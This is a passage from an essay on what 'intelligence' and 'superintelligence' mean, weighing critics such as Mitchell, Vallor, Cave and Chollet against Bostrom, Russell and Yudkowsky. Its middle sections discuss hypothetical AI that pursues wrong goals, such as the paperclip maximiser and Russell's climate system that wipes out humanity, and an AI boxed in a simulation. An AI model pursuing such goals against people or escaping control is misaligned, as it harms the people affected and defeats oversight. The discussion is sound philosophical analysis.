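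The last fallacy Mitchell describes is that intelligence is all in the brain. She traces it to mid-twentieth-century psychologists who treated the mind as a kind of computer, with the body useful only for input and output. In AI, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that a system for manipulating symbols, such as a digital computer, has everything that general intelligence requires. Neural networks later replaced the symbols, but most researchers still gave the body no part in intelligence. Mitchell compares the deep networks of 2021 to a brain in a vat, because they passively took in data and never acted on the world. As an example of the assumption that no body is needed, she quotes a 2020 report whose author thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would be enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software.

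She argues against this picture by citing findings that the brain structures used for thinking are richly connected to those that control sensing and movement. She also cites linguists who argue that abstract concepts depend on bodily ones, as when we speak of grasping an idea. By "embodied" she mostly means acting and perceiving in a loop, though she also includes emotions and the need to eat and sleep, which only a living thing has. Her evidence suggests that human thinking constantly uses the body, and that "intelligence" is a poor name for whatever would remain without the body. Because the evidence is about people, it doesn't show whether a machine could get the same results another way. The report's author had also hedged his claim by adding that the right software might be very hard to create.

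### More than human

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, sees more harm in what people come to believe about themselves than in what they come to believe about machines. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, she describes an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, at a conference in September 2023. She asked him how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine, and why a machine made of silicon could not perform any of the computations a brain does.

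Bengio was asking what machines might do one day, while Vallor's question was whether "superhuman" was the right word for the machines of 2023. She disagrees with computational theories of the brain but considers them respectable. Even if one of them is true, it doesn't follow that an existing program does everything a brain does.

Vallor argues that "superhuman" means human, but more so. Nobody calls a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us, and a forklift isn't superhuman because it can lift heavy things. Superman deserves the name, in her view, because he loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than other people. Bengio's website defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asks whether everything a person does is a task, since someone who plays with a child as if looking for the most efficient solution has misunderstood what playing is.

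Vallor's complaint is only partly right about English. People speak of superhuman strength or patience when they mean more of it than any person has, and a chess program plays superhuman chess in that sense. Vallor allows for this when she distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from *being* superhuman. Her complaint is therefore stronger against "superhuman AI", which describes the whole system, than against "superintelligence", which refers to superiority in one respect. But it is also strong against "superintelligence" if the listener thinks, as many people do, that intelligence is what makes us human.

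Vallor also accuses OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, once meant a machine equal to the human mind, and IBM's definition still requires a self-aware consciousness. OpenAI's charter requires only autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Her history is too simple, because Good's 1965 definition didn't require self-awareness, and neither did the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. But OpenAI's definition is narrower than Good's. Finding a proof that nobody would pay for is an intellectual activity, which Good's definition covers, but it is not economically valuable work.

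Vallor told Nautilus that thinking without experience is "like water without the hydrogen". By that definition, a machine that experiences nothing cannot think, though it could still be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. Vallor would object to calling such a machine intelligent, but she agrees with Bengio that powerful, unpredictable AI in critical infrastructure is dangerous and needs much better governance. She argues that people can say this without calling the systems superhuman.

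### Judgment and the whole person

Vallor focuses on machines' lack of experience, and the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith on their lack of judgment. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", meaning calculation in a broad sense that includes the work of neural networks. He uses "judgment" for deliberate thought that rests on ethical commitment and fits the situation.

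Suppose a hospital program calculates a drug dose from a child's weight, which the record gives as 180 kilograms because a clerk left out a decimal point. The program does the sum correctly, but a nurse who looks at the child knows that the weight is wrong. A programmer can add a rule that rejects absurd weights, which will catch this mistake but perhaps not the next one. Smith's point holds however many rules the program has, because the program can check the number only against its data, while the nurse treats it as a claim about the child and rejects it if the child doesn't match. Smith thought that judgment also requires caring how things turn out, and that no existing or proposed method would produce it.

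An engineer might give the program a camera so it could also look at the child. Smith could answer that it would then be comparing one set of data with another, which is still reckoning. But if the program made no more mistakes than a good nurse, the difference between reckoning and judgment would no longer appear in the results, and a functional definition of intelligence would not capture it. Smith's practical warnings are easier to accept. He feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that call for judgment, and that, impressed by machines, they would come to expect only reckoning from each other.

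*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments, objects to using the word "intelligence" for both people and machines. It argues that the word has a functional sense in AI. John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched the field, wanted machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. Human intelligence, according to the note, is a faculty of the whole person. The note calls this understanding "integral" and includes in it the body, relationships with others, and openness to truth and goodness.

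The note takes some of this from Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished reason, which works towards a judgement step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth inwardly. He considered them two operations of the same intelligence. The note's own examples include an artisan who sees in raw material a form that others cannot see, and a friend who knows the right thing to say. People also learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset, and the note holds that no device working only with data can match such experiences. It concludes, like Pope Francis, that the word "intelligence" can mislead when applied to AI, which is better understood as a product of human intelligence than as an artificial form of it. Andrea Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, a commentary on the note in the Vatican's newspaper, wrote that the first misleading thing about AI is its name.

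Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, a response from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, welcomes its emphasis on the "grandeur of humanity" but argues that human uniqueness needs no theological foundation. The distinction in *Antiqua et Nova* doesn't need one either. A reader who doesn't believe that human intelligence reflects a divine one can still agree that success at tasks is only part of what we admire in an intelligent person.

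The distinction doesn't make capable machines any safer, and the Vatican doesn't claim that it does. Its note warns that people may become less able to control AI systems as the systems get better at learning by themselves. This warning is about intelligence in the functional sense, since a machine could get out of control without having any integral intelligence.

The note's most interesting argument is that if we treat human and machine intelligence as nearly the same thing, we risk valuing people by the work they can do. Human dignity, it says, doesn't depend on any skill and belongs equally to someone who is unconscious. But if so, a machine with greater skill doesn't diminish anyone's dignity, and the word "superintelligence" can demean people only in the eyes of someone who already measures their worth by intelligence.

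### Intelligence as a licence to rule

Many people have measured worth by intelligence. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave asks what people have used the idea of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is. He begins with Plato, who proposed that a philosopher should be king of the ideal state. Plato's pupil Aristotle held that some people are fit from birth to rule and others to be ruled, and that reason marks the difference. This put free men above slaves, men above women, and humans above other animals. For most of the next two thousand years, Cave writes, Europeans gave more weight to piety, and kings claimed power by inheritance or divine right. Aristotle's argument became useful again from the seventeenth century, when colonial powers wanted to justify conquest. They could claim that the peoples they conquered were mentally inferior,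 so governing them was not wrong and was perhaps even a duty.

Supporters of these rankings then tried to quantify them. They first measured skulls, but the evidence had discredited this method by the middle of the nineteenth century. In 1869 the English scientist Francis Galton published *Hereditary Genius*, in which he tried to show that mental ability is inherited and determines success in life. Galton also coined the word "eugenics" and wanted to discourage people of supposedly inferior intellect from having children.

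In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first test resembling a modern IQ test, to find children who were so far behind that they needed special education. He did not design it to rank everyone else, but American psychologists who supported eugenics used it that way. Lewis Terman of Stanford published an expanded version in 1916 and predicted that testing would reveal enormous racial differences in general intelligence. During the First World War, 1.75 million American soldiers took such tests. Carl Brigham, who later created the SAT college-entrance exam, used the results to rank "Nordic" people at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. He eventually admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless, but by then it had helped bring about stricter immigration laws.

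The abstract of a talk by Cave, on the Science of Intelligence website, makes the stronger claim that the notion of intelligence "has always been political". But his own paper describes many centuries in which other qualities mattered more, which is a reason to doubt the "always". In 2026 the linguist Emily Bender made the related objection that the word "intelligence" serves to rank people.

Binet's test began as a way of helping children and became a tool of eugenics within about a decade. Its good origin didn't justify those later uses, so a bad origin can't be enough to condemn every later use. Cave himself says that the history doesn't discredit the whole science of mental testing, on which he takes no side in his paper. It certainly doesn't show that a particular statement about machines is false. But it can explain why "more intelligent" so easily sounds like "better" or "entitled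 to command", and it gives us a reason to check whether an argument depends on that association.

Cave suspects that people fear superintelligence because they have long taken intelligence as a title to power, and so expect a more intelligent machine to dominate them. This may explain why the fear is so common in some circles. But Aristotle claimed that the more intelligent *ought* to rule, while people who worry about superintelligence claim only that it might be *able* to, with or without the right. Colonial history still poses a problem for the claim about ability. Europeans conquered with superior technology, and if they were wrong to take this as proof of superior minds, their conquests are poor evidence that greater intelligence brings power. Bostrom's definition partly avoids this problem, because a system that outdoes people in virtually all domains would also be better at developing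 technology.

### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis expresses the idea that great intelligence might come without wisdom or goodness. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips uses up the Earth's resources to make them.

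The phrase "in principle" limits Bostrom's claim to what is possible and leaves open how likely any combination of intelligence and goal is. "More or less" allows for exceptions. For example, a thermostat is too simple to have the goal of reforming the tax system, and a system whose final goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

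Mitchell thinks the paperclip story depends on a mistaken idea of intelligence. She argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" could exist apart from them. She therefore sees no grounds for imagining a machine with all the speed and precision of a computer and enough ingenuity to outwit humanity, but no common sense. She concludes only that it is "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated.

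Defenders of the thesis can reply that evolution produced human minds under conditions that engineers don't face. A chess program looks ahead and chooses the move that leads to the highest-scoring position. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the program uses the same search to try to lose. In this case at least, the program's skill does not depend at all on its goal. Mitchell could answer that chess requires no common sense, and that drawing conclusions about general intelligence from it repeats the mistake about the monkey and the moon. That answer is reasonable, and it leaves the thesis unproven for systems with general intelligence, which matter most here.

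Her objection is clearer if we separate common sense from values. She quotes AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent climate system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its old level and decides to reduce the human population to zero. If the system does this because it misunderstood the request, Mitchell is right to find the story odd. A machine that cannot tell what people mean by a simple instruction would probably also fail to foresee how they would try to stop it. An article on the Cambridge University Press blog (2017) similarly argues that learning other people's values takes intelligence, and suggests that for now we should worry more about "supersilly" robots than supersmart ones.

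But the system may understand what people want and have no goal of giving it to them. A swindler usually gets his victims' money by knowing what they hope for, and his emotions and common sense don't give him good aims. Mitchell could say that even a swindler wants recognisably human things, such as money and admiration, and that no sane person wants only paperclips. This is true, but a machine with a swindler's aims and far greater ability would still be dangerous.

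In ordinary English, many people would refuse to call the paperclip machine intelligent. They might say it is extremely competent but a fool. Bostrom can accept that description, since his thesis concerns only competence. But it fits less well with his 1998 definition, which listed general wisdom among the things at which a superintelligence far exceeds us. If wisdom includes pursuing what is worth pursuing, the machine isn't wise and so isn't a superintelligence by that definition. The word "wisdom" becomes a wishful mnemonic if it means only knowing how to get what one wants. Bostrom could reply that the machine might judge what is worth pursuing as well as any wise person does, yet not be motivated by that judgement. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such a mind is possible.

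### Putting the definition in place of the word

The best general reply to all these critics is that a technical term does no harm if people use it consistently. Physicists define "work" as force multiplied by distance, so a man who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, but nobody concludes that he is making no effort. Similarly, an author who defines intelligence as success at tasks has claimed nothing about wisdom or experience. McDermott's advice about G0034 suggests that we can check an argument by replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs and seeing whether the argument still works.

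Russell's warning passes this test. He writes that if we give a machine the wrong objective and it is more intelligent than us, "we lose". If we replace the word with its definition, the warning is about a machine that has the wrong objective and is better than we are at achieving objectives. Someone may doubt whether such a machine is possible, or whether being better at most tasks would be enough to win, but the argument doesn't depend on the richer meaning of "intelligence".

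A 2014 newspaper article by Russell, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek is weaker. Cave quotes their claim that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". They add that we cannot predict what we might achieve when AI tools magnify this intelligence, and that an end to disease and poverty is conceivable. An open letter with some 8,000 signatures later repeated the claim about civilization.

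That claim is plausible only if "intelligence" is broad enough to include the patience of people who drained marshes, the honesty that makes trade possible and the kindness of those who founded hospitals. Cave notes that eighteenth-century writers would have put industriousness and frugality first, and that even Galton thought achievement needed zeal and hard work as well as ability. In the next step of the argument, where AI tools magnify intelligence, the word means the ability to solve problems. If it means "success at cognitive tasks" in both steps, the opening claim looks false, and if it has the broad meaning in both, we have no reason to think that AI will magnify honesty or kindness.

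The claim could be read as saying only that civilization could not exist without intelligence, which is true. But civilization could not exist without cooperation either, and increasing one necessary ingredient may achieve little when another is scarce. Better problem-solving might well produce a cure for malaria, but the cure might not reach people who cannot pay for it, and the same ability might not end poverty.

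## Whether intelligence can sit in an isolated brain

Mitchell compared the neural networks of 2021 to a brain in a vat, an idea that comes from a philosophical puzzle about knowledge. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote a well-known story about a man staring at his own brain, credits the idea to Gilbert Harman, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Daniel Dennett*. In his 1973 book *Thought*, Harman asked readers to imagine that an accident had left them as only a brain in a laboratory. In the usual version, a computer sends the brain exactly the signals that its nerves used to carry, so life in the vat feels like life in a body.

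The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* uses the belief that snow is white to set out the sceptical argument. If I know that snow is white, I know that I am not a brain in a vat. But everything would seem the same to me if I were one, so I don't know that I'm not. It follows that I don't know that snow is white. Hilary Putnam replied in 1981 that a word refers to a thing only if its user has some connection with that thing. A brain that had always lived in a vat would never have come across a real vat. Its word "vat" could refer only to something in its computer simulation, so its thought "I am a brain in a vat" would be false.

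Hardly anyone in this debate doubted that the brain would have a normal inner life. John Searle wrote that each of us is already a brain in a vat, with the skull as the vat. If a brain can think perfectly well by itself, it is easy to imagine one that thinks much better.

### What the vat would have to do

Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, asked what equipment the vat would need. A brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its oxygen. It has to float in a fluid that carries off waste, and it needs a supply of blood or something like it. The flow to each region has to vary, because a region needs more blood when it is more active. Brain scanners work by detecting these changes.

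Engineers also could not program the supply in advance, because the apparatus would have to respond to whatever the brain was doing. The brain generates most of its activity itself, and by one estimate it spends no more than 1 per cent of its energy on outside demands. In a body, the brain also controls its own fuel. It makes the adrenal glands release cortisol and adrenaline, the pancreas releases less insulin, and blood glucose rises. The vat would need substitutes for these organs, and the brain would have to control them.

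To supply the brain's senses, a computer would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve to match an imaginary scene, and change the whole pattern each time the brain tried to move its eyes. Dennett had already argued that no computer could calculate all this fast enough or store every possible scene beforehand. Cosmelli and Thompson concluded that the only practical method would be to give the brain real sense organs and limbs that it could control. With these added, the vat would regulate itself, sense things and move about, which would make it a substitute body. They call this their "null hypothesis", meaning that we should assume it until someone shows how to do without a body.

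Thompson and Cosmelli restated the argument in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011) and answered several critics. The philosopher Ned Block holds that the body merely causes the right events in the brain, and that the experience depends directly on those events alone. In his view, a brain in the right state that came together by chance in empty space would have the experience too. Thompson and Cosmelli compare such a brain to a stomach outside a body, which isn't digesting even if it goes through all the same motions. But digestion by definition happens to food, and Block disputes that experience likewise happens between a creature and its surroundings.

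Jesse Prinz objects that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity tracks what a person experiences, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that the relevant experiments compare different perceptions in people who are already awake. Finding what distinguishes seeing a face from seeing a house doesn't explain why the person is conscious at all. Being conscious at all seems to depend partly on deep brain structures that also regulate the body. This is a good reason to keep the question open, but it doesn't show that the body is part of what makes a person conscious.

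Their argument is about consciousness, however, which Good's and Bostrom's definitions leave out. It is also about an organ that evolved and developed inside a body. A computer needs electricity, cooling and repairs, but it doesn't need organs such as a pancreas. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still build a machine with an artificial body, because Thompson and Cosmelli say that a substitute body need not be made of the same materials as ours.

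Human cases also suggest that intelligence needs less contact with the world than consciousness may need. After a stroke in 1995, the French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little except his left eyelid, and he dictated a memoir by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet. His case shows that a person can lose almost all movement and still write well. But his body still kept his brain alive, and he had more than forty years of ordinary life to draw on, so his case doesn't show that a mind could develop without movement.

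### François Chollet's essay

Chollet argued against the intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he explained that the idea of an explosion treats intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, just as height is a property of a building. He thinks intelligence emerges from the interaction of a brain, a body and an environment, so making the brain alone smarter and smarter makes no sense to him.

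The essay argues that every intelligence is specialised to a situation, and that most human intelligence lies outside the head, in culture and tools. Capable people are limited by their environment rather than their brains. On this view, a better artificial brain would run into limits elsewhere, and AI that improves AI would not set off an intelligence explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had charged that people who believe in an intelligence explosion imagine a "brain in jar". Yudkowsky replied that he knew of no major technical writer, including himself and Bostrom, who claimed that problem-solving can go on independently of its surroundings.

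Yudkowsky is right about the definitions, and Good even wanted his machine to have senses. But although Yudkowsky rejects the picture of an isolated brain, he still leaves out the surroundings when he imagines what a machine would do. Later in the reply, he supposes that a machine has learned to design proteins to order, and asks why it wouldn't "just start building von Neumann machines", which are machines that copy themselves. Someone or something would first have to make the proteins, test them, and find out why most of the first batch didn't work.

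### Coins, octopuses and the Moon

Chollet wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that octopuses and humans are each good at being what they are. He doubted that a newborn human brain would last more than a few days in an octopus's body, because it has built-in expectations of hands that grab and eyes in a moving head. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems.

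Yudkowsky answered the theorem with an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. If the coin has come up heads M times and tails N times, the rule of succession of the French mathematician Laplace gives the chance of heads on the next toss as:

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, this is one half. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is 151/227, or about 0.67. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing one half each time, even after a thousand heads in a row. But if some coins are biased, its estimate soon gets close to a coin's bias, whatever that is.

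A program that always gives heads a chance of 0.73 is ideal for a coin with that bias and bad for most others, so Laplace's rule is more general. A person is more general still. If heads and tails alternate perfectly, she will notice and predict the next toss, while the rule stays near one half. These methods can be ranked by how many kinds of orderly world they cope with, even though none is best in every conceivable world. Human intelligence copes with enough kinds for people to have reached the Moon, which octopuses could not do.

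This refutes the theorem as an argument about our world. Legg and Hutter likewise give simple environments more weight, but this reply doesn't need their disputed formula, because a rough ranking is enough. The octopus body is a harder objection to answer. Yudkowsky admitted that the part of the human brain that controls movement might be too specialised to run eight arms, but he pointed out that people could still learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

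The part of Chollet's premise that still stands is that any mind needs some experience of a new situation before it does well there. Yudkowsky accepts this but objects that the mind may not need much experience, and that three days might be enough where people need three decades. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that started with only the rules of Go and surpassed every human player after three days of playing against itself.

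AlphaGo Zero still relied on a lot of experience. It played 4.9 million games in those three days, which was possible because a simulated Go board is exactly like a real one and a computer can play games on it very quickly. A machine can gather experience at enormous speed when a computer can simulate its whole environment, but nobody has an exact simulation of a human liver or an election. Research mathematics is similar to Go in some ways, because a program can check a proof, while medicine is much less so.

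### Brains, books and crowds

Chollet wrote that a gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Because that person's brain was much like ours, the brain alone cannot explain why we have antibiotics and our ancestors did not. Chollet concluded that our brains are modules in a much larger system that includes books, computers, mathematics and other people.

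He also cited children who grew up in the wild and could never learn language afterwards, though he admitted the evidence was scarce. Yudkowsky argues that evolution lets a brain rely on anything childhood always provides. The visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light, but nobody thinks sight is stored in the light. Children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that could do without them, but an engineer might still build one.

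His other reply is that chimpanzees also have bodies, environments and companions, yet humans became much smarter than chimpanzees. This is a fair point. A chimpanzee in a human home hears speech all day and sees people use tools, but it doesn't learn engineering. Our ancestors, who had brains like ours but no libraries, didn't either. These comparisons show that both the brain and accumulated knowledge are necessary, but not how much could be gained by increasing only one of them.

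Chollet drew a stronger conclusion from the importance of culture. He argued that because a whole civilization will build the first superhuman AI, that AI will be no more able than any single person to build something greater than itself. Yudkowsky makes the good point in reply that the first AI need not resemble a single person. It might run faster than a brain, be specialised in programming, and have direct access to its own tools. He added that crowds can be inefficient. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum and had four strong players to advise them.

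That chess game is a poor model of civilization. Thousands of people choosing a single move together largely duplicate one another's work, while a country's doctors, miners and glassmakers do different things and exchange the results. One brilliant person can beat a crowd at chess but couldn't make a pencil from raw materials as cheaply as a factory does.

Chollet's premise may even help his opponents in the case of language models. If much of human intelligence lies in books and computer code, a system that has learned from a large part of what people have written has taken in some of that intelligence. Chollet expected AI systems to contribute to civilization in this way, and civilization to use them to build better ones. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how fast this would happen and how much of it one machine could do.

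The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen had made a related argument five years earlier, in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He was answering Chalmers, who had suggested that people might keep an AI in a simulated world until they knew it was safe. Heylighen thought intelligence could not arise in such a closed system, because it depends on rich interaction with the real world through sensing and acting. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the "Global Brain".

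By "embodied", then, he meant mainly acting and perceiving in a loop. A simulated world can supply a loop, as AlphaGo Zero's board did, but a system inside it can learn only about what its builders put there. Heylighen's network would also count as a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so he was disputing where superintelligence would be found, not whether it could exist. Yudkowsky says it matters little whether there is one agent or a hundred, as long as they pursue goals coherently when seen from outside. The difference would matter to the people in Heylighen's network, since they could refuse to do their part.

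### Geniuses and patent clerks

Chollet argued that if people's brains were what limited them, those with the highest IQs would solve problems that others thought impossible and take over the world, but most of them live ordinary lives. On the podcast, he compared them to Albert Einstein during his years as a patent clerk. He said Einstein became the figure we know because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, which might never have happened.

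The example is a poor one, because Einstein was still a patent clerk when he published the special theory of relativity in 1905. He had no laboratory, and he got further by thinking about other people's measurements than most physicists did with their own equipment. But Chollet is right about the timing, because a clerk with the same brain in 1805 would not have had those measurements.

In a blog post about the essay, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with Chollet on this point. He wrote that people who changed history seldom did so by intelligence alone, and mentioned the sad life of William James Sidis, an American child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. Barak expected that some program would soon reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, but did not think this would be the important thing about it.

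Yudkowsky replied that all human brains are nearly the same. Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, and it had no complicated mechanism that other people lack. Differences among humans therefore reveal little about what a much bigger difference would do. This is correct, but it also limits Yudkowsky's own argument, because the human range is too narrow to show either that extra intelligence achieves little or that it achieves a great deal.

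Chollet concluded from these premises that there will be no intelligence explosion. He wrote that many things already improve themselves. Good robots make better robots, empires use their armies to expand, and rich people invest their profits, but something always slows them down. Science is the nearest thing we have to self-improving AI, and he considered its progress linear, since physics arguably advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before.

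Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially and that some feedback loops, such as the one in a nuclear bomb, are far faster than others. He broadly agreed about the recent pace of science, but blamed human bureaucracy. Barak disagrees with Chollet here. He thinks science has been accelerating because it produces its own tools, as when quantum physics helped engineers build the computers that now help physicists. But he expects further acceleration to come from better tools and understanding generally, rather than from simulated geniuses.

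They are partly measuring different things. Progress may look linear when measured by the number of great theories in physics, but it looks exponential when measured by the value of everything produced. Even that exponential growth is not an explosion, since an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. So economic growth is a counterexample to Chollet's claim that no complex system grows exponentially, but it isn't evidence of the much faster growth that Good predicted.

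### Sixty days of experiments

Chollet compared a smarter brain to a faster conveyor belt, which doesn't by itself increase a factory's output. How far the comparison holds depends on how much of the work is thinking. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 40 spent on thinking and 60 on experiments. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, the project would still take 60 days, which is about 1.67 times as fast.

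The general rule is known to computer engineers as Amdahl's law. If w is the share of the time spent waiting for experiments, and thinking becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

When w is 0.6, thinking ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.56, and thinking a thousand times faster speeds it up by a factor of 1.67. The tenfold increase already gives most of the possible gain, and no further increase in thinking speed can raise the factor above 1.67.

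But better thought could also reduce the number of experiments. If the AI chose them so well that half were enough, the project would take 30 days and the speed-up would be 3.33. If it needed only three days of experiments, the speed-up would be 33. Suppose the 60 days consist of twelve experiments of five days each. A laboratory with enough money could run all twelve at once, but only if none depends on the result of another. A good theorist might see that nine were unnecessary, but neither the money nor the theorist could make cells in a dish divide faster.

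The same formula applies to Yudkowsky's own guess. He imagined AI researchers running at a thousand times normal speed, with computers but without new experiments in physics or biology, and supposed that progress might be 50 times faster. This would require w to be about 2 per cent. That value is conceivable in AI research, where the experiments are themselves computations and, as he noted, the researchers would choose smaller ones. It would be very implausible for testing a drug meant to prevent dementia in old age.

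An intelligence explosion requires the waiting time to keep shrinking as each generation of AI builds the next. One large speed-up isn't enough, because the remaining waiting time would limit how much faster progress could get. Chollet expects a new obstacle to appear whenever someone removes an old one, while Yudkowsky expects intelligent agents to find ways around most obstacles. Nobody can settle this in general, because the answer depends on the obstacles.

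Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, accepts the form of Chollet's argument but is far more optimistic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays the same. He listed several things that might hold progress back, including the speed of the physical world, missing data, and human laws and habits. He nevertheless predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. By the formula, this tenfold speed-up requires unavoidable waiting to be no more than a tenth of the present total. Amodei thinks that clever systems will find better experiments and, in time, ways around many of the other limits.

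Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because it involves no cells or clinical trials. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 on a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. If activity is a rough measure of speed, coding became up to 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times. Amdahl's law gives these figures if coding is a little over a third of the work of producing a release.

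The finding supports Chollet's view, though it concerns tools that mostly help human programmers. Some of the extra activity may also have been code of little value. A system that could test, correct and release its own programs might close much of the gap between code and releases. It would have more trouble increasing downloads, because people have limited time to try new programs.

### One model, two scores

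Chollet later helped to found the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 puzzles allow an unusually clean comparison between a model and its surroundings. The puzzles come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by acting. A model plays them through a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness that favours no company, and 99.9 per cent with one that had OpenAI's own memory features.

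The higher score depended on both the model and the harness, although a headline in The Next Web attributed it to "a harness, not the model". The harness would have scored nothing without a model, and the model scored 37 points less without that harness. Better models clearly matter too. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by any leading model was about 0.5 per cent.

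Which score to use depends on the purpose. To compare models from different companies, the foundation needs to test them all with the same harness, just as a teacher testing mental arithmetic takes away everyone's calculators. Someone who wants to know what Astra could do in a business, or in the hands of a criminal, should look at its score with the best harness available, because that is what people will use.

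The result supports Chollet's view that performance comes from a whole system. It also shows that the picture of an isolated brain fits AI awkwardly, because much of what a language model uses as memory during a long task is in the harness, whereas a person's memory is in the brain. Astra got much better at the puzzles either because its mind improved or because OpenAI removed a bottleneck in its environment with more software, depending on whether the harness counts as part of the mind. Either way, Astra did not need a body to do well, and a machine that is good at programming might one day write such software for itself. This kind of obstacle is much easier to remove than the sixty days of experiments.

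A machine without a body can still interact with the world, since a networked AI agent can send messages, spend money and run programs on other people's computers.

### The most shut-in minds

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence turned the picture round. In *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017), he argued that it is humans who are shut in, because they can communicate so little of what goes on in their heads. He called his measure of this the embodiment factor:

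embodiment factor = computing power / communication rate

Lawrence used an estimate that simulating a whole human brain would require about 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second. A person can communicate at most about 60 bits a second by talking or reading, a figure he rounded up to 100. The ratio of computation to communication is therefore about 10¹⁶. A desktop computer of 2017 performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second and could send about 10⁹ bits a second, so its ratio was about 10. Lawrence compared a human to a Formula 1 car with bicycle wheels, which has a huge engine but can put very little of its power on the road.

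He thought that people make up for this by building detailed models of one another. A screenwriter described to him a scene in which a woman is sitting silently on the sofa when her partner comes home and goes straight to the kitchen to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle boil, she bursts into tears, because she realises that her partner already knows about her mother's death. The sound carries hardly any information, but she can infer a great deal from it because the two know each other well.

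Lawrence calls a mind more embodied when it is more isolated, whereas other writers use "embodiment" because a body connects a mind to the world. He also considered mainly what people exchange in words and left out sight, through which they take in far more than 100 bits a second.

His estimate of the brain's computing power could be badly wrong without affecting the comparison. With the figure of 10¹⁵ operations that Mitchell criticised, the human ratio would be 10¹³, still far higher than the desktop computer's. The choice of machine matters more. A chatbot that used 10¹⁵ operations a second to produce 100 words a second, each carrying about 10 bits, would have a ratio of 10¹², much closer to a person's than to a desktop computer's. The same hardware has a far lower ratio when it sends files to another machine, so the measure depends on who or what receives the output.

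Lawrence's point is strongest for communication between machines. Yudkowsky suspected that Kasparov's opponents lost partly because speech was too slow to combine their thinking. A student must spend years relearning what someone else learned in ten years of practice, whereas a company can copy everything a trained model has learned to a thousand other computers in an afternoon. If most intelligence lies in a network of minds and tools, as Chollet and Heylighen believe, machines may gain more from joining the network than people do.

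Lawrence drew a similar lesson, but he feared systems that are already everywhere and have no awareness, rather than a conscious machine breaking out of its box. He worried that these systems collect data about people and influence their behaviour without their noticing.

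## Skill and tacit knowledge

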